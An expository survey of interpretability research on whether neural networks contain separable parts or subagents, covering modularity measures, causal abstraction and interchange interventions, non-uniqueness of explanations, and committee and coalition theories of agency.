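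The policy comes close to meeting two of the four requirements for a factorization. Its parts are separable, and a simple rule recombines them by putting the scores for the four moves side by side and choosing among them. It is more doubtful that the parts are agents. One could describe the horizontal group as wanting to line up with the goal and avoid collisions, or equally as a rule for turning relative positions into left and right scores, so it is a borderline case like the thermostat. Both groups also learned from the same reward, so they have no conflicting goals to discover.

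The experiment also reveals a problem with structural measures. The division with the highest Q does not necessarily match what the parts do. The standard algorithm for maximising Q divided the two groups into smaller ones, so Soligo and colleagues had to use a different algorithm that they could set to look for exactly two. They suspect that Q works badly on neural networks because neurons in the same layer are not connected to each other.

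### A formal definition of decomposability

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) try to define when a classifier can be divided in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*. They focus on inputs near a decision boundary, where a tiny change would switch the classifier's answer. Two classifiers can have the same accuracy on ordinary test images but disagree about many of these borderline inputs.

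By their definition, a network is decomposable if some set of components meets three conditions:

1. Near the decision boundaries, the recombined components disagree with the original network on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
2. For any two components, the number of units they share, divided by the number that at least one of them uses, is at most γ.
3. Each component uses at most a fraction 1 − η of the network's units.

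Suppose a network has 100 units and two components use 60 each, with 20 shared. The overlap is 20/100 = 0.2, and each component has 60% of the units. If γ and η are both 0.3, the components pass as long as they also reproduce the network's answers. Two complete copies of the network would reproduce the answers perfectly but fail the other two conditions.

To test real networks, Lee, Seong and colleagues create one component for each class, such as "cat" or "not cat", and train a mask that switches off the units that component doesn't need. They generate borderline inputs by altering an image or text until the answer changes and then repeatedly halving the distance to the boundary. After masking, language models mostly kept their answers on these inputs, but vision models often did not. The paper suggests that many visual tasks have intrinsic barriers to decomposition.

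That conclusion is too strong, because a failed search shows only that this method didn't find a suitable division. The masks remove whole neurons or channels, so they would miss functions that share neurons but occupy different directions. Saha and colleagues report this arrangement for content and style in vision models. The result also depends on the four thresholds, including how close to a boundary an input must be.

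The definition is still useful because it states separability and recombination precisely enough that a network can fail to meet them. It does not require the division to be unique, and its components are class detectors, which are not agents in any interesting sense.

### Modules without agents, and agents without modules

An edge detector in a vision network can be a module without being an agent. It might subtract the brightness of one pixel from that of its neighbour, so that values of 200 and 10 give 190 and two equal values give 0. It could have strong internal connections and few external ones, and removing it could ruin the recognition of shapes while leaving colours intact. It would then pass every test in this section. But like the bracket-closing component, it isn't an agent, because it does not choose between options.

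Even if a network's modules are cleanly separated, finding them therefore cannot establish that the network has subagents, only that it has parts that could be tested for agency.

An agent-like process also need not occupy a separable part of the network. Suppose a transformer contains a planner that has its own entries in the list of numbers that the layers share. We can rotate the axes of this list and adjust the weights that read and write it to compensate, much as the earlier example replaced a and b with a + b and a − b. Apart from some details of how the model rescales the list, its behaviour stays the same. The planner is as much of an agent as before, but it no longer has its own entries. The Sokoban network's planner is a real example of an agent-like process with no compact location, since its plan is spread over channels in all three layers.

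Two subagents might also share most of their units. Suppose both use the same 4,000 units for general knowledge about the world, and each has another 500 for its own goal. Their overlap is 4,000/5,000 = 0.8, so they would fail any reasonable version of the second condition above. Yet an experimenter could disable either goal by ablating its 500 units, and the other subagent would still work. This arrangement is plausible because a network gains little by learning the same facts twice.

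This argument is weaker if the two supposed subagents share all their units, directions and weight components, because an experimenter could not then remove one and keep the other. It would be hard to say why the network contained two agents rather than one that behaves differently in different situations.

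## Causal abstraction and the problem of uniqueness

A researcher who suspects that a network contains two subagents can describe how the two would interact, then change the network's activations and check whether it responds as the description predicts. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a description is correct. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes it as a foundation for interpretability research, and compares studying a network to studying the weather or an economy, where people make sense of a huge number of small quantities by grouping them into a few larger ones.

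The theory relates two causal models. The low-level model is the network itself, whose variables are its activations. The high-level model is a simple algorithm with a few variables. An alignment map translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables. (The name has nothing to do with aligning AI to human values.) The algorithm is a correct abstraction of the network if, for every permitted change i to the activations,

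τ(Run(network with change i)) = Run(algorithm with change ω(i))

Here Run gives the resulting values of all the variables, τ is the alignment map, and ω(i) is the change to the algorithm that corresponds to i. Changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and applying it to the algorithm.

### Two evaluators and an arbiter

Suppose a network steers an animal left or right in a game. The hypothesis is that the network contains two evaluators and an arbiter. One evaluator scores each direction for food, and the other for safety. The arbiter adds the two scores for each direction and picks the direction with the higher total.

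| Scores for (left, right) | Input A | Input B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food evaluator | (3, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Safety evaluator | (0, 1) | (6, 0) |
| Total | (3, 2) | (6, 2) |
| Choice | Left | Left |

An interchange intervention runs the network on input A but replaces some of its activations with those from input B. Here the experimenter would replace only the activations that supposedly hold the food evaluator's scores. The algorithm then predicts totals of (0, 2) + (0, 1) = (0, 3), so the network should go right. This is a fairly demanding prediction because the network goes left on both inputs without the intervention, so it can't go right just by copying its answer from B.

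Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. With two possible moves, guessing gets about 50%. Many swaps leave the predicted choice unchanged, and a network without evaluators could get those right. The test therefore needs many swaps that should change the choice.

A perfect match on every possible swap would show that the network has internal variables that play the roles of the two evaluators' scores. It would not show that the evaluators are agents, because a food evaluator that reads its scores from a fixed table would pass as easily as one that works out where the food will be. Each evaluator would still need a separate test of agency.

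### Searching for the variables

The experimenter also has to know which activations to swap. Swapping single neurons, like ablating them, can fail because a variable may be spread across several neurons. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues illustrate this with a network that receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. It stores the inputs in two neurons, but along axes tilted by 20 degrees. For the inputs (1, 1) the neurons hold 1.28 and 0.60, and for (0, 1) they hold 0.34 and 0.94.

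Suppose an experimenter wants to change the first input from 1 to 0 and keep the second at 1. Swapping only the first neuron's value gives 0.34 and 0.60, which correspond to inputs of about 0.12 and 0.68, a combination that never occurs. If the experimenter undoes the tilt, swaps the first coordinate and tilts the result back, the neurons' values are 0.34 and 0.94, which are correct for (0, 1).

In a real network nobody knows the angle in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it:

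1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many dimensions each of the algorithm's variables may occupy.
2. The method rotates the layer's activations, replaces the chosen dimensions with values from another input, and rotates the result back.
3. It compares the network's output with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch. The network's own weights stay frozen.
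4. The researcher measures IIA on swaps that the method did not train on.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses this procedure to look for the mechanism that lets language models keep using the right pronoun for someone. It notes that standard DAS requires a manual search over the number of dimensions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses a looser version that allows any invertible linear map, not just rotations.

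DAS has had some successes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes one on a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two answers. In a network trained on this task, researchers could not find groups of neurons that held the two intermediate answers, but they found both after a rotation.

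However, the researcher chooses the algorithm first and then searches for any map that makes it fit. A good fit is therefore better evidence when a wrong algorithm would have been harder to fit.

### The theorem about unrestricted maps

With no limits on the map, it would not be hard at all. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

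1. The set of possible inputs is countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images satisfy this.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input disappears on the way through.
3. In every layer, each possible output has at least some activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
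5. The network solves the task.

The match covers swaps between values that actual inputs can produce, which are the ones researchers normally test.

The two evaluators show roughly why this is possible. Suppose a network has no evaluators and has memorised which way to go on each input. By the second assumption, input A produces a distinctive pattern of activations, so a map can label that pattern "food (3, 1), safety (0, 1)". After the swap, the labels become "food (0, 2), safety (0, 1)". The map can translate these back into any pattern of activations that makes the network go right, and the third assumption guarantees that such a pattern exists. The network now appears to contain a food evaluator, a safety evaluator and an arbiter, although all of the evaluation happens in the map.

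The same construction could map the network onto an algorithm with one evaluator or five instead of two, as long as the algorithm gets the right answers and fits in the available neurons. If unrestricted maps are acceptable, then "this network contains two subagents" means only that its outputs are consistent with two subagents.

Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such maps, since the theorem shows only that they exist. They used reversible neural networks as the maps and tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete a sentence with the name of the other person, the same task that Cao and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded the order in which the two names appeared.

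With these flexible maps, IIA reached 100% on randomly initialized language models of every size. The theorem does not cover these models, because they could not do the task. In a smaller experiment on the task with two pairs of objects, the most complex map reached over 80% IIA on an untrained network. The rotations used in ordinary DAS found the intermediate answers much more easily in the early layers than in the third. This difference vanished with flexible maps, which matched every layer almost perfectly.

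A random network has learned nothing, so a score of 100% on one must mean that the map has learned the task. This problem was already known from work on probes, since a powerful enough probe can also learn a task itself rather than reveal what information the network encodes. Interventions were supposed to avoid the problem by testing what information the network uses, but they don't if the map is powerful enough.

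The searches sometimes failed. One algorithm for the task with pairs copied the first object and did the rest in a single step. The theorem applies to it, but its IIA stayed around 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small for this algorithm.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations become unique once the maps are simple. Identifiability is the property that only one explanation satisfies the stated criteria. The test used a network small enough to check almost everything, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. Its task was XOR, which means outputting 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1.

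They searched in two directions. In the first, they started with circuits, which are parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is deleted. For each circuit, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. In the second, they started with an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that could hold its intermediate values with an IIA of 100%.

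| What they looked for | How many fitted perfectly |
| --- | --- |
| Circuits that compute XOR alone | 85 |
| Readings of each circuit as logic gates | 535.8 on average, 45,543 in all |
| Algorithms, out of two tested | 2 |
| Locations for those algorithms | 159 |

The network has only 18 connections, so the 85 circuits must overlap heavily, and many probably differ by a connection or two. This makes the counts less worrying than they sound. I am more worried that both algorithms fitted. XOR can be computed as "at least one input is 1, but not both", or as "the first is 1 and the second isn't, or the reverse". These use different intermediate steps, and an explanation of this kind should identify which steps the network takes.

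The problem also got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of locations for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one location, and none had just one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity for each gate. This is mildly encouraging for large models, which use the same neurons for many tasks.

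#### The simplest explanation is not always unique

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows with a simple example why choosing the smallest explanation doesn't solve the uniqueness problem. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two nodes, P and Q, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Either node alone can reproduce the behaviour, so there are two smallest circuits, and both are wrong because the network uses both nodes.

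Intervening on single nodes solves this problem. If X is 1 and an experimenter sets P to 0, the circuit consisting only of P predicts an output of 0, but the real network still outputs 1 because of Q. The same experiment on Q rules out the other small circuit, leaving only the circuit with both nodes. In this case, the extra experiments restore uniqueness without a preference for simplicity. The same situation could easily arise with subagents if two parts of a network pursued the same goal and each could achieve it without the other.

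#### Pretrained language models

Nobody can list all the circuits in a large model, but researchers can start with one explanation and look for rivals. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) does this in pretrained language models from three families. It takes groups of neurons of the kind researchers report as explaining an answer, and tests every subset of each group. Rival explanations turn up often for answers the model is unsure about, but less often for confident ones. This suggests that results from the tiny XOR networks overstate the problem for some behaviours. But the study only searches within groups already chosen, so it would miss a rival made of other neurons.

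The circuits researchers find also depend on how they search for them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven reasonable choices in the search and gets different circuits. It also measures what these circuits do and finds that they are not interchangeable versions of the same thing.

### Restricting the map

The most common reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Their own results give this some support. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a flexible map fitted almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model could do the task. A linear map fitted well only towards the end, and its IIA rose roughly in step with the model's ability, as we would expect from a measure of what the model has learned.

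Another argument for linear maps is that each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can easily use information that is available in linear form. The next layer is probably not using information that takes a ten-layer network to extract. Geiger, Harding and Icard find this plausible, and say that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. But such variables do occur in small recurrent networks, which, when trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, can store each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude, and no rotation can separate the two.

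Sutter and colleagues are less willing to rely on linearity. They cite evidence that some concepts in networks are non-linear, and report that the IIA of even linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so these maps too may have partly learned the task. Their intuition is that their results favour linear representations, but they say they can't justify this formally.

Linear maps rule out the wildest explanations, but they do not make a division into subagents unique. For example, suppose the original hypothesis about the two evaluators is correct. We could still count half of each safety score as part of the food evaluator's score.

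| Scores for (left, right) | Input A | Input B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed evaluator (food + half of safety) | (3, 1.5) | (3, 2) |
| Remaining evaluator (half of safety) | (0, 0.5) | (3, 0) |
| Total | (3, 2) | (6, 2) |

The totals are the same, and the new scores are a linear, reversible function of the old ones. An experimenter who swaps the mixed evaluator's scores from B into A should expect totals of (3, 2) + (0, 0.5) = (3, 2.5), and the network will go left, as predicted. Every other swap will match its prediction too. Since "half" could be any other fraction, there are infinitely many of these divisions. Allowing only rotations doesn't make the division unique, because rotating the two evaluators' axes by a small angle also produces new pairs. An algorithm with a single evaluator, which computes the total directly, would also pass every test of its one variable.

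These divisions give different results when an evaluator is removed. On input B, removing the original safety evaluator leaves (0, 2), so the animal goes right, while removing the remaining evaluator in the second table leaves (3, 2), so it goes left. If the safety evaluator were a harmful subagent, someone who relied on the wrong division would remove only half of it.

#### Limiting complexity or fixing the map

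A more flexible approach would allow non-linear maps but penalise complexity. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the complexity needed for a perfect match fell as the models learned the task, so a measure that combined accuracy with complexity could distinguish a trained model from a random one. It is hard to decide how much weight to give each, and researchers who use probes have argued about the same trade-off for years without agreeing on an answer.

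People keep using flexible maps because they raise the score. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition to locate causal variables in language models, describes two entries that add non-linear steps to DAS. It warns about how much the more powerful entry can fit. The other is considerably more limited because it applies only one simple non-linear function.

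*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) avoids the trade-off by using a fixed map instead of learning one. It keeps some of the network's activations as they are and discards the rest. A fixed map can't learn the task, so a good score is evidence about the network. But the method considers only divisions along the network's own units, so it would miss evaluators that share neurons, as the parts of Saha and colleagues' tanh networks did. It also doesn't show whether a different fixed map would have worked as well.

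### Testing on new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard respond to the theorem differently, comparing it with an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle. Putnam and Searle argued that if running a program only requires some mapping between physical states and the program's states, then nearly everything runs nearly every program. Philosophers mostly replied that the mapping must also preserve causal relations. The new theorem is a stronger version of the argument because it applies even to mappings that meet this requirement.

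They accept the conclusion that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, in the minimal sense that one can use the algorithm to control the network. But an algorithm the network implements doesn't necessarily explain it, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on inputs that were not used to find the map.

They give an example of a match that seems wrong. A circuit receives four inputs in two pairs. It checks whether the inputs in the first pair match, but never uses the result. It separately computes the final answer from all four inputs. A suitable map makes this circuit equivalent to one that compares the inputs within each pair and then compares the two results. Under this map, the unused check appears to be an essential step, even though an experimenter could change that step alone only by rewiring how the circuit computes its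 final answer. In a search for subagents, such a map can make a component that has no effect on the output look like an evaluator that helps determine it.

Testing on new inputs does catch at least some bad maps. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names, but its IIA was low on sentences with different names. A real mechanism for picking out the other person should work for names in general. Geiger and colleagues also cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle changed versions of a task, such as prices in a different currency.

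Testing a map on new inputs is probably the best single remedy for arbitrary maps, and it does not require deciding in advance how networks store information. How much it helps depends on how different the new inputs are from the training examples. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps generalised to new examples of the kind they were trained on, including in random networks. Testing on new inputs also cannot separate the food and safety evaluators from their mixed versions, because the two make the same predictions on every input.

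To separate those, a researcher has to say in advance what each evaluator should respond to. Changing only the food in a scene should change the food evaluator's scores but not the safety evaluator's. Changing only the dangers would change both the mixed evaluator's scores and the remaining evaluator's. This decides between the two only for a researcher who has a reason to expect one evaluator for food and another for safety. A researcher who expected an evaluator that weighs food against half the danger would make the opposite choice.

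### Stricter interventions

Another gap in ordinary IIA is that it doesn't intervene on most of the network. Suppose the animal's network also tends to repeat its last move, which the two-evaluator hypothesis doesn't mention. If the last move happened to be the same in every test, swapping the evaluators' scores would never reveal this tendency.

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) therefore propose a measure called causal abstraction error. It changes several variables at once and adds noise to the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. If those parts are irrelevant, the noise should make no difference. They compared the measure with more than thirty others on simulated systems whose correct explanations they knew, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, and an old microprocessor. In six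 further experiments, they planted a subtle error in the explanation. IIA detected two of the errors, and causal abstraction error detected all six.

The new measure usually needed only about 30 interventions, but rarer errors take more to find. If an explanation is wrong on a fraction p of cases, the number needed is proportional to 1/p, regardless of the network's size. If a hypothesis omitted a subagent active on one input in 10,000, it would take about 30,000 random tests to have a 95% chance of encountering that subagent at least once.

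This restores much of the uniqueness when the rival explanations leave something out, as the one-node circuits did in the example with P and Q. It is much less effective against overly complex maps, and the paper acknowledges that a sufficiently complex map could still pass. The mixed evaluators would also pass, because they leave nothing out.

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) deals with hypotheses that are right on only some inputs. It tests swaps between pairs of inputs in both directions, links the pairs for which both directions work, and then looks for groups of inputs that are almost all linked to one another. This helps distinguish a hypothesis that is slightly wrong everywhere from one that is exactly right on most inputs and useless on the rest, since either could produce an average IIA of 80%. A subagent that is active only in certain situations would be expected to produce the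 second pattern. The method shows where an explanation holds, but not whether a rival explanation also holds on the same inputs.

### How much uniqueness to ask for

No method will identify a variable completely, and none needs to. If the food evaluator's scores were all doubled and the arbiter halved them, we would still call it the same evaluator. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, prove which changes are harmless. They consider a representation divided into blocks that each hold one concept. One can reversibly recode the contents of any block and rearrange the coordinates, keeping track of where they go, without invalidating any explanation built on those blocks. Any other recoding invalidates at least one such explanation.

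In the example, the food scores for left and right form one block and the safety scores form another. Storing the food scores as a sum and a difference changes nothing important. Moving half of each safety score into the corresponding food score does matter, because one can then no longer set the original food scores without consulting the safety block.

So a subagent could be a well-defined block even if its internal coordinates are arbitrary. This is a sensible standard for uniqueness, but the theorem takes the blocks as given. Statistical methods can recover blocks under some assumptions, such as that the contents of different blocks vary independently. That might hold for food and safety in a designed game, but it is less likely for two subagents in one network, which would see the same inputs and learn from the same training. Zaghw and colleagues tested the transfer of interventions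 between models only in a small synthetic experiment.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a method for judging whether two networks work in the same way without identifying how either one works. The method makes variants of each network by altering components that seem irrelevant to the task, then checks whether the variants' activations are as similar to the other network's as to those of the network they came from. Sun and Toneva tested it on 600 transformers built to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, using six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

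They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of completing sentences with the right name. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits. The method could help check whether retraining a network produces the same division each time. But it can't identify the division, and it needs a list of irrelevant components, so some of the uncertainty about circuits also applies to it.

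The last option is to accept several explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. If we want an explanation in order to predict or control a network, several may work equally well, and we can choose the most convenient.

This is reasonable for many uses of interpretability, but it limits what we can claim about subagents. Physicists can convert exactly between Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations, and neither implies that some part of the world has wishes of its own. Someone who accepts both the original evaluators and the mixed ones can still predict every move the animal makes. But they can no longer say that the network contains an evaluator that cares only about food, because an equally good description includes no such evaluator.

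## Dividing a network's output into a coalition of preferences

A researcher who can't separate the food evaluator from the safety evaluator in a network's activations could start from the network's choices instead. People explain their own behaviour this way when they say that part of them wants dessert and another part wants to lose weight. Several researchers have formalized this idea. Their results are informative about when a coalition of agents could produce a given set of choices or probabilities, but much less informative about which coalition actually produced them.

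### A committee in which everyone has a veto

Decision theorists usually describe an agent by a utility function. One common justification is that an agent without one can be exploited. For example, someone who would pay to swap A for B, B for C and C for A will keep losing money and end up with what they started with.

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth points out a gap in this argument in *Why Subagents?* (2019). Suppose an agent refuses to swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, and also refuses to swap a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. It isn't indifferent, because an indifferent agent would accept a free swap in either direction. Nobody can exploit it through a cycle of trades, but no ordinary utility function over toppings describes it.

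A committee of two can describe these preferences if both members must approve every trade. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so each vetoes any trade that would lose its topping. Both would accept a trade for a pizza with both toppings.

Wentworth argues that a committee like this can represent any preferences that never go in a circle. Each option gets a position in a space with several dimensions, chosen so that the agent prefers B to A exactly when B is higher on all of them. Each dimension is then one member's utility. The smallest number of dimensions that works is called the order dimension, and it is two for the pizzas. If there are finitely many options, a finite committee is always enough.

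The argument also covers preferences that depend on history. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. Wentworth treats "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as two different states, which makes the preferences consistent. Financial markets have a similar hidden state, the distribution of wealth among traders. A market can be impossible to exploit and still have no utility function of its own.

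A market really does consist of agents, but the argument supplies a committee for any system with suitable preferences, whether or not it has parts that want anything. The committee isn't unique either. These two committees approve exactly the same trades:

| | Plain cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First committee, member 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First committee, member 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
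| Second committee, member 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Second committee, member 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In the first committee, each member cares about only one topping. In the second, both members like both toppings and disagree only about which is better. Someone who sees only the trades can't tell which committee made them, or whether a single agent that dislikes change did.

### A contract that merges the members

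Wentworth later decided that such a committee wastes an opportunity. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and a co-author imagine themselves, as John and David, choosing a pizza together. They receive a few random offers and accept one only if both prefer it to what they have.

| Utility of each topping | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
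| For John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| For David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John vetoes going from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes going from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni. They can solve this by signing a contract, before any offers arrive, in which each gives up his veto with some probability. They choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as they would without the contract.

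Suppose that without the contract they would get mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 40%. The contract might move 10 percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and another 10 from anchovy to pepperoni, giving 20%, 30% and 50%. Each person's average utility then rises by 0.1. Wentworth and his co-author conclude that subagents have an incentive to keep making such contracts until the group acts like a single agent with one utility function.

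They note that an outside process, such as gradient descent, could do the same job as the contract. If training does this, a well-trained network's choices will look like those of one agent even if the network contains several.

Elliott Thornley, who had proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that accept being shut down, disagreed in the comments. Thornley's alternative is the Caprice Rule, under which an agent never makes a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good for every member and better for at least one. If John and David foresee that they can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, they will make both trades without a contract, and their preferences can stay incomplete. If they don't foresee this, they don't know they are missing anything, so they have no reason to change their preferences.

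Wentworth replied that agents can think ahead and still not know which offers they will get. Thornley answered that agents can treat an uncertain future offer as a lottery and apply the same rule. This is a good defence of incomplete preferences in an agent that plans ahead, but it is less helpful for a network whose preferences come from training. Thornley accepts that training might make complete preferences hard to avoid.

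The contract argument also requires John and David to expect the same offers. Otherwise, they may not find probabilities that suit them both. One commenter pointed out that some trades can't be reversed. If John and David each want to live, neither will sign a contract that gives up a veto over his own death in exchange for better pizza later.

### Coalitional agency

Richard Ngo takes the other side of this dispute in his theory of coalitional agency. He wants the subagents to keep their separate interests, because merging them into one utility function would lose something important.

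Suppose Alice and Bob each get one unit of utility per cake, and they merge into an agent whose utility is a weighted average of theirs. With ten cakes and weights of 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob, giving Alice x cakes and Bob the rest scores 0.6x + 0.4(10 − x) = 4 + 0.2x, so the merged agent gives Alice all ten. With equal weights, every division scores 5, so the agent is indifferent between them. No choice of weights makes it prefer a fair division to all others.

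A commenter replied that two agents who care only about their average number of cakes should be happy with such a merger. Suppose they have ten coins to spend, and a cake costs one coin for one agent and two for the other, with each equally likely to get the lower price. If all the money goes to the agent with the lower price, each gets ten cakes half the time, an average of five. If they split the money equally, each averages only 3.75.

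Ngo agreed with the calculation but not with the conclusion. Under this deal, both parties have a reason to lie about what their cakes cost, and whoever's cakes turn out to cost more has a reason to break the agreement. Ngo therefore wants subagents to use procedures in which honesty is their best strategy, such as letting one person cut a cake and the other choose a piece. In Ngo's sketch, subagents combine their predictions through a betting market, bid in auctions for the right to carry out plans, and vote on values.

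The main objections are:

- If every agent consists of subagents, the division never ends. Ngo answers that it ends at subagents with very simple tasks, such as picking up a cup within the next second, for which planning and habit are hardly different.
- Some capable agents have no obvious subagents. A conventional chess program, for instance, has one search procedure and one way of scoring positions. Ngo's reply is that subagents matter when an agent has to form new concepts and can't calculate everything, because a crude rule of thumb can then catch a mistake in a clever plan.
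- Selection may remove the conflicts. An agent whose parts fight each other wastes effort, so evolution or training could turn the parts into cogs that serve one purpose.
- The theory lacks a definition of a goal. A comment in *Scott Garrabrant rejects the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives axiom* makes this complaint. The same discussion compares coalitional agency to an organisation that decays because too many departments have a say in every decision.

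The third objection seems the most serious for trained networks, because training normally adjusts all the parts to reduce the same error. Ngo's evidence for subagents with their own strategies comes largely from humans. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo argues that inner conflict in humans is hard to describe without supposing that the subagents have some awareness of their situation. Even if Ngo is right about humans, this is only weak evidence about networks, which develop very differently.

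### Agents as probability distributions

Lee and colleagues offer a much more precise theory that applies directly to language models. Each agent is a probability distribution, and its utility for an outcome is the log of the probability it assigns to that outcome. They justify this choice by pointing out that language models are trained to give a high log-probability to the words that actually come next.

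The logarithmic pool then has a simple interpretation. Averaging the members' utilities and turning the result back into probabilities gives exactly

P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

where the β are the members' weights, which sum to one, and Z rescales the results. This is the kind of averaging that Ngo, a co-author, criticises in the cake example.

The pool also matches the last step of most language models. The model computes a score for each word, and the softmax function exponentiates the scores and rescales them into probabilities. If each score is a sum of contributions from several components, the output is a logarithmic pool of the distributions that the separate contributions define. Members are therefore easy to find in a network, but any component that adds to the scores qualifies as one, including a component that only helps to close brackets.

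To decide whether a member benefits from the coalition, Lee and colleagues define its welfare gap:

Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ]

The first term is the member's average utility when the coalition chooses the outcome, and the second is its average utility when it chooses alone. A coalition is strictly unanimous if the gap is positive for every member.

Suppose a chatbot can respond to a question with an answer, a joke or a lecture, and two equally weighted members have these preferences:

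| | Answer | Joke | Lecture | Welfare gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member 1 | 0.7 | 0.299 | 0.001 | +0.087 |
| Member 2 | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.299 | +0.087 |
| Pool | 0.953 | 0.024 | 0.024 | |

The joke's pooled weight is the square root of 0.299 × 0.001, or 0.017. The lecture has the same weight, and the answer's weight is still 0.7. Dividing each weight by the total of 0.735 gives the bottom row. Member 1's average utility is −0.531 nats under the pool and −0.618 nats alone, a gain of 0.087 nats, and member 2 gains the same amount. Each member assigns almost no probability to the other's second choice, so pooling shifts probability toward the answer, which both members like best.

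By this measure of welfare, member 1 gains mostly because the probability of its favourite outcome, answering, rises from 70% to 95.3%, and it would gain even more if the chatbot always answered. That makes it unclear why member 1 would ever joke when it acts alone. If its probabilities describe the mix of responses it wants, moving away from that mix shouldn't count as a gain, but if they only show which responses it likes best, it should always choose its favourite.

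### When members lose

With only two possible outcomes, two members with different preferences can never form a strictly unanimous coalition. If xᵢ is the probability that member i gives to "yes" and x is the pool's, the welfare gap simplifies to

Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) × log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ))

Suppose two members assign "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. With equal weights, the pool assigns it about 0.79. The second member gains 0.08 nats because "yes", which it already favoured, becomes more likely, but the first loses 0.25. If the members instead assign "yes" 0.9 and 0.2, the pool assigns it 0.6, and they lose 0.66 and 0.55 nats respectively. Lee and colleagues prove that, with two outcomes, the pool's probability always lies between the two members' probabilities, so one member loses if they favour the same outcome and both lose if they favour opposite ones. They also prove that, with three or more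 outcomes, strictly unanimous coalitions exist for any number of members.

A linear pool, which averages the probabilities themselves, never produces a strictly unanimous coalition. It is equivalent to picking one member at random and letting it decide. For the chatbot, the linear pool is 70% answers, 15% jokes and 15% lectures. Each member loses about 0.85 nats because it gets the response it dislikes most 15% of the time instead of 0.1%.

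Some sets of members can't form a strictly unanimous coalition, whatever their weights. Suppose three members each assign 98% probability to a different outcome and 1% to each of the other two. A member gains only if the pool assigns its favourite more than 98%, and only one outcome can have that much, so at most one member can gain. Strict unanimity therefore requires substantial agreement among the members.

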